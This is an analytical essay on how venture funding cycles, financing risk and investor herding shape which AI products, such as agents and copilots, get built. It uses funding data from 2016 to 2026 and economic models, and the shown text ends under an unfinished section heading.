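# How venture funding cycles influence which AI systems get built and deployed

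## How venture capital works and where AI funding stands

Venture capital is money that specialist funds invest in young private companies in exchange for shares. Under 0.5% of the firms founded in the United States each year receive any, according to *Venture Capital Booms and Startup Financing*, a review of the economic research by Janeway, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2021). Yet venture-backed companies account for nearly half of American stock market listings, and at the end of 2019 they did over three quarters of the research and development that US public companies reported.

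AI now receives more venture capital than everything else combined. According to the OECD's February 2026 policy brief, *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*, the science came from decades of government-funded research, and venture investors sped its spread into products. Investors have backed AI in waves, each with its own favoured terms: expert systems, chatbots, self-driving cars, copilots, agents. Some observers think these waves decide what gets built. Others think investors only follow what has become possible, or that even a wasteful wave funds useful experiments. The dispute matters because agents, the current favourite, act with little human approval, and a rush of money could put them into use before anyone knows how to secure them.

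### How a venture fund works

A venture fund invests money from limited partners, which are mostly institutions such as pension funds, sovereign wealth funds and university endowments. Each commits a small share of its assets. The fund's managers choose the startups, help to govern them and keep a share of any profit. The usual contract, according to Janeway and colleagues, gives the fund a ten-year life. The managers invest over the first few years, then try to turn the fund's shares into cash for the limited partners through an exit, meaning a stock market listing or a sale of the startup to another company.

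Successful exits usually come seven to ten years after the investment, so a ten-year fund has little time to spare. Managers also have to ask limited partners for their next fund well before the last one has paid out. Until then, they can show mostly paper valuations, based on the prices at which later investors bought into their companies. The median fund started in the past decade has returned less cash than its limited partners paid in, partly because many of those funds are still young, according to the April 2026 edition of the *PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor*, a quarterly survey by the data company PitchBook and the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), the US trade body.

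Managers use staged financing, funding a startup through a series of rounds that each depend on its progress since the last. A seed round pays for a prototype and a first test of demand. Series A pays for building out the product and the team, and Series B and later rounds pay for new markets, more products and, in AI, computing power. In the first half of 2026, the median US round was $3.0 million at seed, $19.4 million at Series A, $40 million at Series B and $74 million at Series C, according to the July edition of the *PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (2026).

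Economists treat each round as the purchase of an option. Investors fund an experiment, learn about the technology or the market, and then either put in more or walk away, so a failure costs them only what they have paid so far. This is harder on founders, because a startup that has spent its Series A needs someone to fund its Series B, and by then investors may have lost interest in the whole field. Financing risk is the risk that a sound startup fails because other investors will not fund its next round. Rick Zullo, who runs the early-stage firm Equal Ventures, said in an interview in the July survey that growing companies with good cash flow often look like "zombies" in venture portfolios when they are out of fashion. Zullo has an interest in promoting his own strategy, but the structure of staged financing makes his complaint plausible. AI startups have recently faced the opposite conditions,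 with a median gap between rounds of 1.3 years in early 2026, compared with 1.8 years for other startups.

Most of a venture fund's returns come from a few winners. Suppose a fund puts $5 million into each of 20 startups and wants to triple its $100 million. If ten return nothing and nine return twice the investment, the fund has $90 million back, and the last company has to return $210 million, or 42 times the amount invested in it. Missing the one company that grows enormously therefore hurts a fund much more than backing a failure. A startup with a small chance of becoming huge can look better than one that will probably do quite well, and managers have reason to own a stake in whichever field might produce the next giant.

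Exit value was extremely concentrated in the first half of 2026. PitchBook and NVCA counted $2.19 trillion in US venture-backed exits over that period. About nine tenths of it came from the rocket company SpaceX's $1.7 trillion stock market listing and its earlier $250 billion purchase of the AI developer xAI. More than 800 other exits made up the rest.

### Booms, hype cycles and fashions

A venture boom is a period when venture investment, overall or in one field, rises far above its usual level, and it can be identified from deal data. Janeway and colleagues list booms in electronics in the 1960s, personal computers and biotechnology in the 1980s, the internet from 1997 to 2000, clean energy from 2004 to 2006, and blockchain from 2016 to 2018.

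A hype cycle is a pattern of attention in which expectations of a technology rise and disappointment often follows. The term is a useful description, but not every technology follows the pattern. Janeway and colleagues cite a study by Goldfarb and Kirsch of 58 technologies over 150 years, only some of which set off speculative bubbles.

Investor fashion means that many investors favour one kind of company at once, beyond what the prospects of those companies explain. A chart of funding cannot establish this, because it does not show what investors would have done on prospects alone. Economists have studied 46 new products, from cars and lasers to penicillin, that reached the market well before a formal venture industry existed. They repeatedly found a rush of new firms followed by a shakeout. Nobody knew at first what customers wanted, so many firms tried many variants, and most of the firms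 closed once a dominant design emerged. A crowd of similar startups followed by a crash may therefore mean that investors copied one another, or that firms were still finding out what customers wanted.

People close to the market tend to think that both are happening. In April, PitchBook and NVCA's analysts attributed the AI boom to enthusiasm for the technology, the efficiencies it already brings young companies "and, largely, FOMO", the fear of missing out. This is informed opinion that the analysts did not test.

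A copilot is an AI assistant that suggests work for a person to accept or reject. An agent is an AI system that uses tools and permissions to carry out a task over many steps with little human approval. In programming, a copilot proposes the next few lines of code and waits for the programmer's decision. An agent takes a bug report, searches the code, edits several files, runs the tests and submits a fix, and a person reviews the work afterward, if at all. Some products can do either, depending on how the customer sets them up, so the difference lies partly in how people use a system.

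### AI funding from 2016 to 2026

US startups raised $412.7 billion in the first half of 2026, more than in any earlier full year. AI companies raised $355.9 billion of that, or 86%, in only about 43% of the deals. Rounds of $100 million or more ("megadeals") made up 87.5% of the total, and all smaller rounds added up to $51.4 billion.

The table gives PitchBook and NVCA's figures as of June 30, 2026. The AI shares and the last column follow from their totals.

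| Year | All US venture ($bn) | AI ($bn) | AI share of value | AI deals | Everything else ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 83.7 | 12.3 | 15% | 1,734 | 71.4 |
| 2017 | 93.7 | 16.1 | 17% | 2,253 | 77.6 |
| 2018 | 149.7 | 29.9 | 20% | 2,802 | 119.8 |
| 2019 | 156.3 | 38.3 | 25% | 3,207 | 118.0 |
| 2020 | 176.1 | 49.8 | 28% | 3,517 | 126.3 |
| 2021 | 358.6 | 121.2 | 34% | 5,248 | 237.4 |
| 2022 | 236.6 | 84.1 | 36% | 5,220 | 152.5 |
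| 2023 | 166.2 | 70.6 | 42% | 4,965 | 95.6 |
| 2024 | 215.2 | 115.8 | 54% | 5,840 | 99.4 |
| 2025 | 319.2 | 209.0 | 65% | 6,827 | 110.2 |
| 2026, first half | 412.7 | 355.9 | 86% | 3,258 | 56.8 |

AI's share of venture funding has risen every year, including the years when AI funding fell. Between 2021 and 2023, the money going to AI companies dropped by 42% but the number of deals dropped by only 5%, so the average deal shrank. The average has since grown far larger than in any earlier year on record. It was about $7 million in 2016 and about $109 million in the first half of 2026, though a few giant rounds pull the 2026 figure up.

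The last column shows that funding for everything outside AI fell by more than half after 2021. It has hardly changed since 2023 and was on pace for a similar total in the first half of 2026. So the AI money of the past three years has mostly added to other venture funding, without shrinking it further. Deals under $100 million show a similar pattern. Their share of all venture money fell from 43.8% in 2024 to 12.5% in the first half of 2026, but their dollar total rose from about $94 billion in 2024 to an annual rate of about $103 billion in 2026.

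For the third quarter, NVCA reports that the total through September reached $515.8 billion, with 82.7% going to AI. It does not give AI's share of the third quarter alone, but a subtraction does:

- AI funding through September: 82.7% of $515.8 billion, or $426.6 billion
- AI funding in the third quarter: $426.6 billion less $355.9 billion, or $70.7 billion
- All funding in the third quarter: $515.8 billion less $412.7 billion, or $103.1 billion
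- AI's share of the third quarter: 70.7 divided by 103.1, or roughly 69%

NVCA puts the third quarter at $98.4 billion, which implies that PitchBook has since raised the first-half total by $4.7 billion. AI's true share for the third quarter is between 67% and 72%, depending on how much of that addition went to AI companies. The same method gives about 82% for the second quarter, after a reported 89% in the first. The worldwide share for the third quarter looks similar, at almost two thirds, according to International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026), which uses Crunchbase data.

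The fall from 89% to 69% in half a year probably reflects the timing of a few rounds rather than a change in investor sentiment. Huxiu's *2026年前三季度全球初创融资达6790亿美元，美国风投资金转向AI算力与国防产能* (2026), a Chinese-language analysis that also cites Crunchbase, found no giant round in the third quarter but a record 27 rounds of $1 billion or more. All these figures stop at the end of September, before AI share prices fell that autumn.

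Published figures are reliable for the direction and rough size of the AI funding boom, but not for exact percentages. Revisions of a few percentage points are normal, partly because databases add small deals long after they happen. In April PitchBook and NVCA put AI at 63.5% of US venture money in 2025; by July the figure was 65.5%. For 2024, NVCA (2026) gives 50.9% in its yearbook, while the July data work out at 54%. Worldwide totals differ more. The OECD, using the Preqin database, counted $427.1 billion of venture investment in 2025, with 61% going to AI. SiliconANGLE's *PitchBook* (2026) reported PitchBook's count for the same year as $512 billion, a fifth higher. Both sources put AI's share above half.

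### What the totals include

"AI company" is a tag in a database. The OECD assigns it from Preqin's categories and from an automated search for keywords in the descriptions of what companies do. PitchBook's AI and machine learning tag covers OpenAI and Anthropic, and also Stripe, which processes payments, Ramp, which like Stripe is a financial technology company, and Notion, which makes software for notes and documents. All of them use AI, but few people would think of them first when they hear that AI took 86% of venture funding. Nearly every software company now has some AI in its product, so part of the rise since 2016 may reflect relabelling, and nobody has published an estimate of how large a part. (Startups with the tag also command higher valuations, which raises the separate question of whether the label itself brings in money.)

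The announced size of a funding round can also overstate how much new money it brings in. Investors often pay for the largest rounds in instalments, or include sums they had already promised. PitchBook and NVCA note that investors had previously committed $15 billion of the $65 billion round that Anthropic announced in the second quarter of 2026. That is about 4% of all AI funding in the half-year, so excluding it would not change the overall picture, though it is more than the whole AI field raised in 2016.

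Much of this "venture" money comes from investors other than venture funds. PitchBook counts almost any outside purchase of shares in a startup, whether the buyer is a venture fund, a corporation, a hedge fund or a sovereign wealth fund. From the start of 2021 to mid-2026, US venture funds raised about $763 billion from their limited partners, while US startups took in about $1.7 trillion. Foreign funds and money left over from before 2021 account for some of the difference. Corporations and large asset managers account for much of the rest, and their investments are concentrated in the biggest rounds. Rounds with at least one such investor made up $379.4 billion of the $412.7 billion raised in the first half of 2026, although that figure includes what other investors put into those rounds.

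### Frontier laboratories and application startups

The most important division in AI funding is between frontier laboratories, which train the most capable general-purpose models, and application startups, which build products on those models. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are frontier laboratories. Cognition, which sells a coding agent, and the maker of the code editor Cursor are usually classed as application startups. SpaceX has agreed to buy Cursor's maker for $60 billion.

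A few funding rounds for AI laboratories dominate the 2026 figures. Five companies took $195.6 billion in the first quarter, or 73.2% of all US venture money: OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, the self-driving company Waymo and the data company Databricks. Tech Jack Solutions, a trade site, lists the rounds as $122 billion for OpenAI, $30 billion for Anthropic, $20 billion for xAI and $16 billion for Waymo, which is consistent with PitchBook's total. Including Anthropic's $65 billion in the second quarter, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI raised $237 billion in six months, two thirds of all AI funding and 57% of all US venture funding.

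Without those four rounds, which were raised by three companies, AI's share of first-half venture funding drops from 86% to about 68%. That is very close to the estimate for the third quarter, which had no rounds of that size. About two thirds therefore seems a fair estimate of AI's share of the ordinary venture market.

The remaining $119 billion includes money for Waymo, chip makers, data centre builders and defence companies such as Anduril, as well as application companies. No published series separates out the startups that build on other companies' models, and the available breakdowns use other categories. The OECD found that companies in IT infrastructure and hosting took $109.3 billion of the world's $258.7 billion of AI venture investment in 2025. PitchBook's *A Fork in the Road* (2025) compares "horizontal" platforms, which serve many industries, with "vertical" applications for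 a single industry. The platforms had far more of the money, while the number of deals was growing faster in vertical applications. Horizontal platforms also made up about a third of the 20 largest AI exits and 91% of their disclosed value, according to Crowdfund Insider's *AI Venture Funding Reaches New Highs in Q1 2026, Report Reveals*.

The two kinds of company also spend money differently. A laboratory has to pay for scarce researchers and enormous amounts of computing before it has anything to sell, while an application startup can rent a finished model and release a product quickly. By June 2026 OpenAI had raised $181.9 billion in total and Anthropic $124.3 billion, while Cognition, one of the most valuable application startups, had raised $1.7 billion. Amy Wu Martin of the venture firm Menlo Ventures told PitchBook and NVCA that application companies need less capital, but that investors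 now pour money into those that succeed early, which widens the gap between them and their rivals. Application companies are also easier to start now that building technology costs less, which the July survey attributes partly to cheap AI coding tools and ready-made models. An estimated 5,674 US companies of all kinds raised their first venture round in the first half of 2026, a record pace.

Ginger Chambless of JPMorgan, writing in the same survey, says venture capital has split into two businesses. Some managers take large, long-term positions in a handful of frontier companies, which she likens to private infrastructure finance. Others follow the traditional model of spreading smaller sums across early-stage AI startups. Staged rounds, financing risk and the search for one big winner apply most directly to those startups. Their founders choose whether to sell a copilot or an agent, and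 they need a venture fund to back that choice. The laboratories determine how capable the underlying models are, and they raise money from investors with other motives, including corporations that want a strategic tie. Evidence about how venture funds pick seed-stage companies may not apply to a $65 billion round, and rounds on that scale account for most of the dollars.

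## The case that investor fashion sets the direction and pace of AI products

People who hold this view think an AI startup's plans depend heavily on what its investors expect other investors to want. Technical progress limits what a startup could build, but it usually leaves many possible products, most of which need years of outside money. Founders therefore build whatever looks easiest to fund again, and release it early enough to raise the next round. This can happen even if each investor is acting sensibly, given what the others are doing.

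### Guessing what later investors will want

Many venture investors specialise by stage. A seed fund rarely has enough money to carry a startup to profitability, so it relies on larger funds to finance later rounds. Janeway and colleagues conclude that early investors have to forecast which startups later investors will back, and think this helps explain why early-stage investment swings so sharply between boom and bust.

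A fairly small group of investors controls much of the late-stage money. The top 50 firms raised over half of all venture capital between 2014 and 2018, and Lerner and Nanda, in *Venture Capital's Role in Financing Innovation*, worry that so few investors shape where so much of it goes. A 2021 working paper by Bernstein and others, described by Janeway and colleagues, found that fewer startups got early funding as late-stage money grew after 2014, especially in the industries where it grew most. They argue that a few late-stage partners made bigger investments rather than more investments. A startup that received one of these gained a huge advantage over its rivals, so early investors did better by joining others in backing the apparent leader than by funding several different approaches. That pattern may not have lasted, since a record number of US companies were on course to raise a first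 round in 2026.

Founders then adjust to what investors want. For example, a founder might have software that reads insurance claims and suggests a decision to a clerk. It could be a sound business as a copilot, but her seed investors tell her that the big funds are looking for agents. She changes the pitch, which soon affects whom she hires and what the product may do without the clerk's approval.

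Investors describe this pressure themselves. In the July PitchBook-NVCA survey, Ginger Chambless of JPMorgan wrote that money remains scarce for startups without a distinctive AI story or a good claim to lead their market. Nisha Dua of the early-stage firm BBG Ventures said that many venture investors are crowding into what her firm calls "the commodity middle", which includes general-purpose AI tools and thin products built on other companies' models. Dua markets her fund as an alternative, so she has reason to exaggerate the crowding. Neither comment shows how many founders changed their plans.

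AI startups find it easier to raise more money. Among companies that raised their first round in 2025, 12.1% of AI companies had raised a second by mid-2026, compared with 6.9% of the others. A seed investor who wants a quick follow-on round has good reason to choose AI. But the same gap would appear if AI startups were simply performing better.

### A worked example of financing risk

Suppose a seed fund pays $5 million for a stake in a startup. If someone funds the next round, the stake has a 20% chance of paying $50 million and otherwise pays nothing. If nobody funds the next round, the startup closes and the stake is worthless. Writing *p* for the chance of a next round, the expected gain in millions of dollars is:

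*p* × 0.2 × 50 − 5 = 10*p* − 5

If the next round is 90% likely, the fund can expect to gain $4 million. At 50% it can expect to break even, and at 40% it can expect to lose $1 million. The technology, team and customers are the same in each case.

Another startup in this example is less ambitious and can become profitable on its seed money alone. A $5 million stake in it has a 50% chance of paying $12 million, so the expected gain is $1 million whatever other investors do.

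| Chance of a next round | Expected gain, startup that needs one | Expected gain, startup that does not |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $4 million | $1 million |
| 60% | $1 million | $1 million |
| 50% | zero | $1 million |
| 40% | −$1 million | $1 million |

The fund prefers the ambitious startup when the chance of a next round is above 60% and the modest one when it is lower. The same arithmetic applies to two equally promising startups in different fields. If later investors like one field and have tired of the other, only the startup in the favored field gets funded.

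*Financing Risk and Innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2017) models where a startup's chance of a next round comes from, which the example does not explain. Each period a startup may fail, find a buyer or need another round, and all investors see the same public signal of whether others are inclined to fund. Funding depends on this signal except for startups that are strong enough to raise money in any market or too weak to raise it in any.

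Fear that a startup won't raise its next round stops investment only if it lowers the value of investing today. If each round is a good bet on its own, investors should fund both this round and the next, and the fear turns out to be wrong. In the model, the fear makes investing today less valuable by lowering the sale price, because a startup that cannot raise money elsewhere is less able to refuse a low offer.

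The values that Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf use for their graphs illustrate the size of the effect. A startup needs $100 a round. Each time, it has a 50% chance of finding a buyer, a 20% chance of failing and a 30% chance of needing another $100. The buyer pays $300 in a hot market and $100 in a cold one. The market has an 80% chance of staying as it is, and investors want a 10% return. Their equations then put the investment's value, net of cost, at about $23 in a hot market and −$35 in a cold one.

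A richer investor does not solve the problem. Suppose a fund has enough for two $100 rounds and the market turns cold after the first. The second round is now as bad an investment for the fund as for anyone else, so the fund will not make it. Because the fund can foresee this, the first round is less attractive too. At $5 million a round and a 10% required return, only an investor ready to commit $50 million to one startup would be safe. A fund could instead provide the money for several rounds upfront, but it would then be unable to stop if early results were bad. The option to stop is worth most when the outcome is very uncertain, so financing risk does the most harm to the most innovative startups.

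Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf conclude from this that very new technologies may need hot markets to get started. Those who think investor fashion shapes AI products accept the mathematics but point out that a hot market helps new ideas in the favoured field, while equally new ideas elsewhere face a cold one.

### Herding and shared stories

Financing risk explains why investors care about each other's opinions. It does not explain how they settle on agents, say, rather than something else.

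Investors may follow fashion to protect their reputations. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers who worry about how others judge their ability may copy one another and ignore what they know. In their model, able managers tend to see the same truth while poor ones see random noise, so agreeing with others suggests ability. A manager who fails alongside others can also "share the blame" (Moreno de Barreda, 2011, *Reputational Herding*). Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, found that herding does not generally require able managers to see the same truth, so the result applies more widely.

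Venture managers fit this description quite well, because they have to raise their next fund before anyone knows how the last one did. If AI agents disappoint, a manager who backed them along with everyone else can blame the market, an excuse that isn't available to a manager who lost money on something unusual. But a single enormous success makes up for many failures, so a venture manager has more to gain from being different and right than most managers do.

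Investors can also herd because they learn from each other's choices. *Was there too little entry during the Dot Com Era* (Goldfarb, Kirsch and Miller, 2006) models this for the internet boom, when many investors believed that online companies should "get big fast" by spending heavily to win customers before rivals could. In the model, investors start out believing that large-scale businesses are most likely to succeed. Each investor studies one opportunity privately and sees what earlier investors chose, but not why. In the worked example, after five large bets in a row, the sixth investor bets large whatever its own research suggests. Later investments then add no new information, and the belief can survive until results come in.

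For the internet, the results took years to appear. During the 1998 Christmas season, the press judged online shops by their sales and customer numbers, and profit became the test only after Christmas 1999. Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel (2023) include a related mechanism in a model of the whole economy, where a new technology of uncertain quality can set off a slow boom and a sudden crash.

Goldfarb and colleagues also looked at internet startups that had sent business plans to one venture firm between 1998 and 2002, and followed them to 2004. Close to half survived for five years, a rate about the same as or higher than in other young industries. Startups with money from private investors were no more likely to survive than those without. Goldfarb and colleagues suggest that investors put too much money into too few companies, and that the belief in getting big fast discouraged founders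 who might have succeeded with something smaller. This is the best precedent for the fashion view, because the internet was a real opportunity and a shared belief still seems to have distorted how companies pursued it. However, the evidence is indirect, because the researchers inferred investors' beliefs largely from press coverage, and their model can produce many histories besides the one that happened.

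Stories can spread a belief further. Goldfarb and Kirsch, in *Bubbles and Crashes*, studied 58 major innovations that appeared between 1850 and 1970. They concluded that a speculative bubble is more likely when nobody knows how a technology will make money, when investors can buy shares in companies devoted to it, when a simple story aligns their beliefs, and when many of them are inexperienced. Their most telling case is arc lighting, which spread at different speeds in Cleveland and London partly because of how people paid for it. After Charles Brush demonstrated his system in Cleveland in 1879, wealthy local businessmen funded it and held on to their shares. In London, small investors could easily trade shares in companies selling the same system, and a bubble grew and burst in 1882. Parliament then passed a restrictive law with the support of gas companies, and much of London still had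 no electric light in the early 1890s.

Using the study as proof that stories cause bubbles is partly circular, because Goldfarb and Kirsch call a boom and bust a "bubble" only if it came with an influx of novices and an identifiable story, which are two of their four causes. They also studied share prices and mostly public markets, whereas venture investors are professionals. But professionals can be new to the job too, and Goldfarb and Kirsch calculate that investors with less than five years in venture capital made 10% of venture investments in the early 1990s and 40% in 2000.

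*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025), a sociological paper, argues that venture capital and hype reinforce each other. Investors encourage founders to promise too much, the promises attract more money, and the fear of missing out pushes everyone to act sooner. Vague terms work best because a company can change its plans, or what it calls them, when a promise fails. "Agent" is one such term, since the line between agents and copilots is blurred. The paper is a theoretical reading of public statements by AI leaders and does not measure how much money this language attracts.

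### Large exits as signals

SpaceX is buying Cursor's maker, a four-year-old company, for $60 billion. According to PitchBook-NVCA, the deal will be the second-largest acquisition of a venture-backed company, after SpaceX's purchase of xAI.

A sale like this changes the calculation for investors in every similar startup. In the worked example, if investors come to believe that a success will pay $100 million instead of $50 million, the chance of a next round that they need to break even drops from 50% to 25%. Later investors make the same calculation, so the next round also becomes more likely.

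Investors have rushed into new technologies many times before. Goldfarb and Kirsch count 127 stock market listings of airline and aircraft companies after Charles Lindbergh flew the Atlantic in 1927, and describe a similar rush of attention to the internet after the browser company Netscape listed its shares in 1995. According to *Like Sheep to the Slaughter*, a passage from a book about the internet bubble, once Amazon had an 18-month lead over traditional shops, investors and founders started looking for the same opening in every other product category.

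Investors who follow a big exit may be responding to evidence rather than fashion. SpaceX's offer is evidence that coding agents are valuable, and a sensible investor should take it into account. The fashion view holds only if investors read too much into the offer, and there is some reason to think they might. The PitchBook-NVCA analysts wrote that few acquisitions outside healthcare had been notable and that the SpaceX deals did not mean exits had become easier in general, so a founder who copies Cursor may not find a similar buyer.

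### Why the pace might be too fast for security

The same pressures could affect how soon a startup releases its product. The typical gap between funding rounds is about six months shorter for AI startups than for others, so they have less time to show progress. According to the PitchBook-NVCA analysts, companies that raised money quickly at high valuations now need fast growth to raise more, or they may have to accept a lower valuation.

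Investors also expect more revenue. A few years ago, the informal rule was that a startup needed about $1 million in annual recurring revenue before its Series A. The investment firm DataTribe now puts the figure for a strong Series A at nearer $3 million (Zorz, 2026, *AI security took more than one in three cybersecurity seed funding deals*). More startups are also competing for each Series A round, because the number of seed-funded companies is growing while the number of rounds has stayed roughly flat since early 2025. The reward for reaching a Series A has grown too. In the third quarter of 2026, the median Series A company was worth nearly 4.6 times the median seed company, up from less than three times at the end of 2024.

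A startup usually meets these revenue expectations by putting its product into use. If it charges $30,000 a year for an agent, it needs about 33 customers to reach $1 million and 100 to reach $3 million. With 100 customers, its agent is working inside 100 organisations, with access to their files and accounts, before the company has raised its Series A.

The same engineers could spend the spring connecting the agent to more customers' systems or making it more secure. Securing it would involve restricting its permissions and testing it against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the material an AI system reads. New connections bring in revenue that investors can see at the next funding round, but the benefit of preventing an attack doesn't appear in the accounts.

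Suppose, in the financing-risk example, that security work slows sales enough to cut the chance of a next round from 90% to 70%. The fund's expected gain falls from $4 million to $2 million. To make up for that, the work would have to raise the startup's chance of eventual success from 20% to about 26%. It might well do so if large customers refuse to buy an insecure agent, and the work would then also bring in revenue. If customers do not check, the founder has a financial reason to put off the security work. These numbers are invented, but the example shows that the argument depends on how soon buyers reward security.

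Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, describes a similar "novelty trap", in which money is plentiful but funders expect quick results, so developers exaggerate how fast and inventive they are and play down safety and reliability. The paper's examples include Baidu cheating on an image-recognition benchmark and Amazon misrepresenting its facial recognition software. Both were large public companies, so the examples show commercial pressure in general more than the effect of venture funding. *Like Sheep to the Slaughter* describes dot-com founders who were optimistic, in a hurry and happy to agree when their backers urged them to grow fast.

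The higher revenue bar makes it harder to argue that investors alone decide what startups build, because a startup with $3 million in revenue has persuaded customers too. The bar may also have risen simply because AI products sell faster than older software did. Supporters of the fashion view can answer that investors chose the field at the seed stage, before the startup had any revenue, and that founders face the same pressure to sell quickly whatever the reason for the higher bar.

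### What the position has to show

Financing risk affects only startups that can raise money in a good market but not in a bad one. The theory does not predict how many startups are in this position. If there are few, investor fashion has little effect, however much investors copy each other.

Supporters also have to show that investors changed what founders built, and didn't just pick founders who already wanted to build agents. The best test is a change in the supply of money that had nothing to do with technology, and economists have found a few such natural experiments. If investor fashion drives product development, investment should also have moved into agents before the models could do the work, or far exceeded what customers were buying. Finally, supporters have to show that the products depended on the money. Large laboratories and established software companies can build agents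 without a seed fund's approval, and if they would have released much the same products anyway, venture fashion mainly decided who owned them.

The claim about pace needs separate evidence, because investors could rush startups without having chosen their field. If investors set the pace, startups that must raise money soon would release agents earlier, and with weaker defences, than similar startups with years of funding left. If both groups release equally insecure agents, the cause is probably something else, such as competition or customers who do not ask about security.

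## The case that investors follow capability and demand

Capability and demand explain the agent boom more simply than investor fashion does. Models became able to do work that customers would pay for, founders noticed, and investors put money where sales were growing. Investors may well copy one another, but on this view copying mostly affects which of several similar startups gets funded. Even if every venture fund had preferred copilots in 2026, somebody would still have sold agents, because the models could run them and companies wanted to buy them.

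### Crowds and shakeouts without venture capital

A field can fill with similar startups, most of which later fail, without venture investors following one another. The 46 products that Gort and Klepper (1982) studied came to market before there was a venture industry, and they went through the same rush and shakeout. Gort and Klepper dated each industry from its first sale, and its shakeout from the point when firms began leaving faster than others entered. Klepper and Miller (1995) report in *Entry, Exit, and Shakeouts in the United States in New Manufactured Products* that new manufacturing industries commonly lose half or more of their producers in this way.

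In product life cycle theory, this pattern comes from uncertainty about what customers want. At first people may not know what the product is for. Janeway and colleagues mention that one early use of the telephone was to broadcast entertainment into homes. In Gort and Klepper's account, as Agarwal (1998) describes it, the early rush comes from people outside the existing firms who have useful information and enter the market to use it. Today, an insurance clerk who knows which claims waste the most time could do this by renting a model and trying to build the product herself.

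Jovanovic and Tse (2009), in *Entry and Exit Echoes*, explain shakeouts without assuming any uncertainty about customers. When an industry starts, many firms buy equipment at the same time, so their equipment also becomes obsolete together. By then some firms can no longer adopt the latest technology, and they quit instead of buying again. A machine is worth keeping until falling prices reduce what it earns to the cost of its upkeep. If upkeep costs 5% of the purchase price each year, the interest rate is 7% and technology improves by 10% a year, their equation gives the first machines a life of 16 or 17 years. If technology improves by 20% a year, that life falls to just over ten years.

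Real industries roughly follow this rule. The price of penicillin fell by 57% a year and its shakeout began after seven years, while the price of zippers fell by 4% a year and their shakeout began after 63. Electric shavers are an exception, because their price fell slowly but their shakeout began after eight years. Only eight products had complete data. Still, a wave of failures among AI startups would be unsurprising even if investors had judged well, because a product built around one generation of models may be obsolete when the next arrives.

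Fashion among investors could still have played a part in some of these industries, since London's arc-lighting bubble also happened without venture funds. A shakeout therefore doesn't favour either account.

### A boom and crash among rational investors

A crash in share prices does not prove that investors were foolish either. Pástor and Veronesi (2009), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, built a model in which everyone is rational and prices still soar and collapse. A new technology appears, and nobody knows how much it will raise productivity. A few small firms try it while the rest of the economy keeps the old methods. Investors learn from the results, and the whole economy switches over only if the expected gain is large enough, because the switch is irreversible. If switching costs nothing, the expected gain has to exceed:

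½ × (*γ* − 1) × *A* × *σ*²

Here *γ* measures how much people dislike risk, *σ*² is the remaining uncertainty about the gain, and *A* increases with how long people will have to live with the decision. At the start the expected gain is zero and the uncertainty is high, so the sensible choice is a small trial.

Good results from the trial raise the profits investors expect, which pushes up the new firms' shares. They also make it more likely that the whole economy will come to depend on the technology. If it does, a disappointment would hurt everything investors own rather than one small holding. Investors therefore demand a higher return for holding the shares, which lowers the price they will pay.

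Suppose investors expect a company to pay them $100 in ten years. If they want a return of 5% a year, it is worth $61 today. Good results double the expected payment, and the price rises to $123. If investors then want 12% a year because so much else depends on the same technology, the price falls to $64, even though the technology works as well as they had hoped. (The numbers are invented and ignore the time that passes between these steps.)

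In Pástor and Veronesi's model, nobody can predict the crash. The crash appears in the historical record partly because historians study the technologies that succeeded. Pástor and Veronesi found patterns consistent with the model in two periods. Between 1997 and 2002, the Nasdaq index's volatility tripled and its sensitivity to the wider market doubled, and US productivity growth sped up afterward. Railroad shares fell further than other shares up to 1857, about when they think investors became sure that railroads would spread across the country.

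Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025) applied the model to AI and predicted that share prices would fall relative to earnings as AI's economic importance became clearer. Anthropic's stock market listing in late 2026 valued it at about $1.5 trillion, below an earlier expectation of $2 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). The lower valuation is consistent with the model, but also with AI going out of fashion among investors.

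Pástor and Veronesi also take the invention as given, so their model can explain why the invention's price rises and falls but not whether investors influenced what people invented, which is the most important question here.

### Experienced investors in hot markets

Gompers and co-authors (2008) tested how venture investors behave in a boom, using data from 1975 to 1998. According to a summary by Janeway and colleagues, when the stock market signalled opportunity in an industry, the venture investors who knew that industry best put more money into it, and those investments performed no worse. If these investors had simply been caught up in the excitement, they would likely have overpaid or backed weaker companies, and their results would have suffered.

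This is good evidence that a rush of venture money can be a sensible response to opportunity, at least among experts. It may apply less to the many novices of the internet boom, and Gompers and co-authors used data that end before that bubble burst.

Good performance may also come from good timing. Janeway and colleagues cite a 1994 study by Lerner, which found that experienced venture investors are especially good at taking companies public when the market peaks. An investor who buys into a fashionable field and sells before the fashion ends can do well even if the products aren't good.

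### New firms since ChatGPT

A technology can also attract investment by making startups cheaper to test. After cloud computing arrived in 2006, startups could rent computers in small amounts instead of buying them before they had customers. According to research that Janeway and colleagues review, more startups then became worth funding, and early-stage venture investment grew substantially.

Generative AI seems to have had a similar effect on new firms. Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2026), in *Prompted to Start*, ranked US industries by how much of their work people do with generative AI, based on what users ask Anthropic's Claude. They compared the more exposed half with the less exposed half, before and after the tools came out in late 2022. The number of new firms grew by over 20% more in the more exposed industries. Monthly business registrations show the gap opening in late 2022, with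 no sign of an earlier trend.

ChatGPT also excited investors in those months, so the timing alone can't show whether the technology or investors' enthusiasm led people to start these firms. But the new firms increasingly appeared in places with little venture capital, and their founders' profiles emphasized technical skills more and fundraising less. These founders were probably not responding to what venture funds wanted. However, hardly any new firms raise venture capital, so we can infer little from this result about how venture-backed startups choose their products.

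Bena and colleagues also classified startups in the Crunchbase database founded between 2020 and 2024. Of the startups they could classify that were founded in 2023 or later, 42.8% sold a product that depends on generative AI. Of all the startups selling such products, 57% built them for a particular industry or workflow and only 9.6% built autonomous agents. The small share building agents suggests that founders were not all following investors' enthusiasm for them, though the sample ends before the largest rise in AI funding.

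### What agents could do and what customers paid

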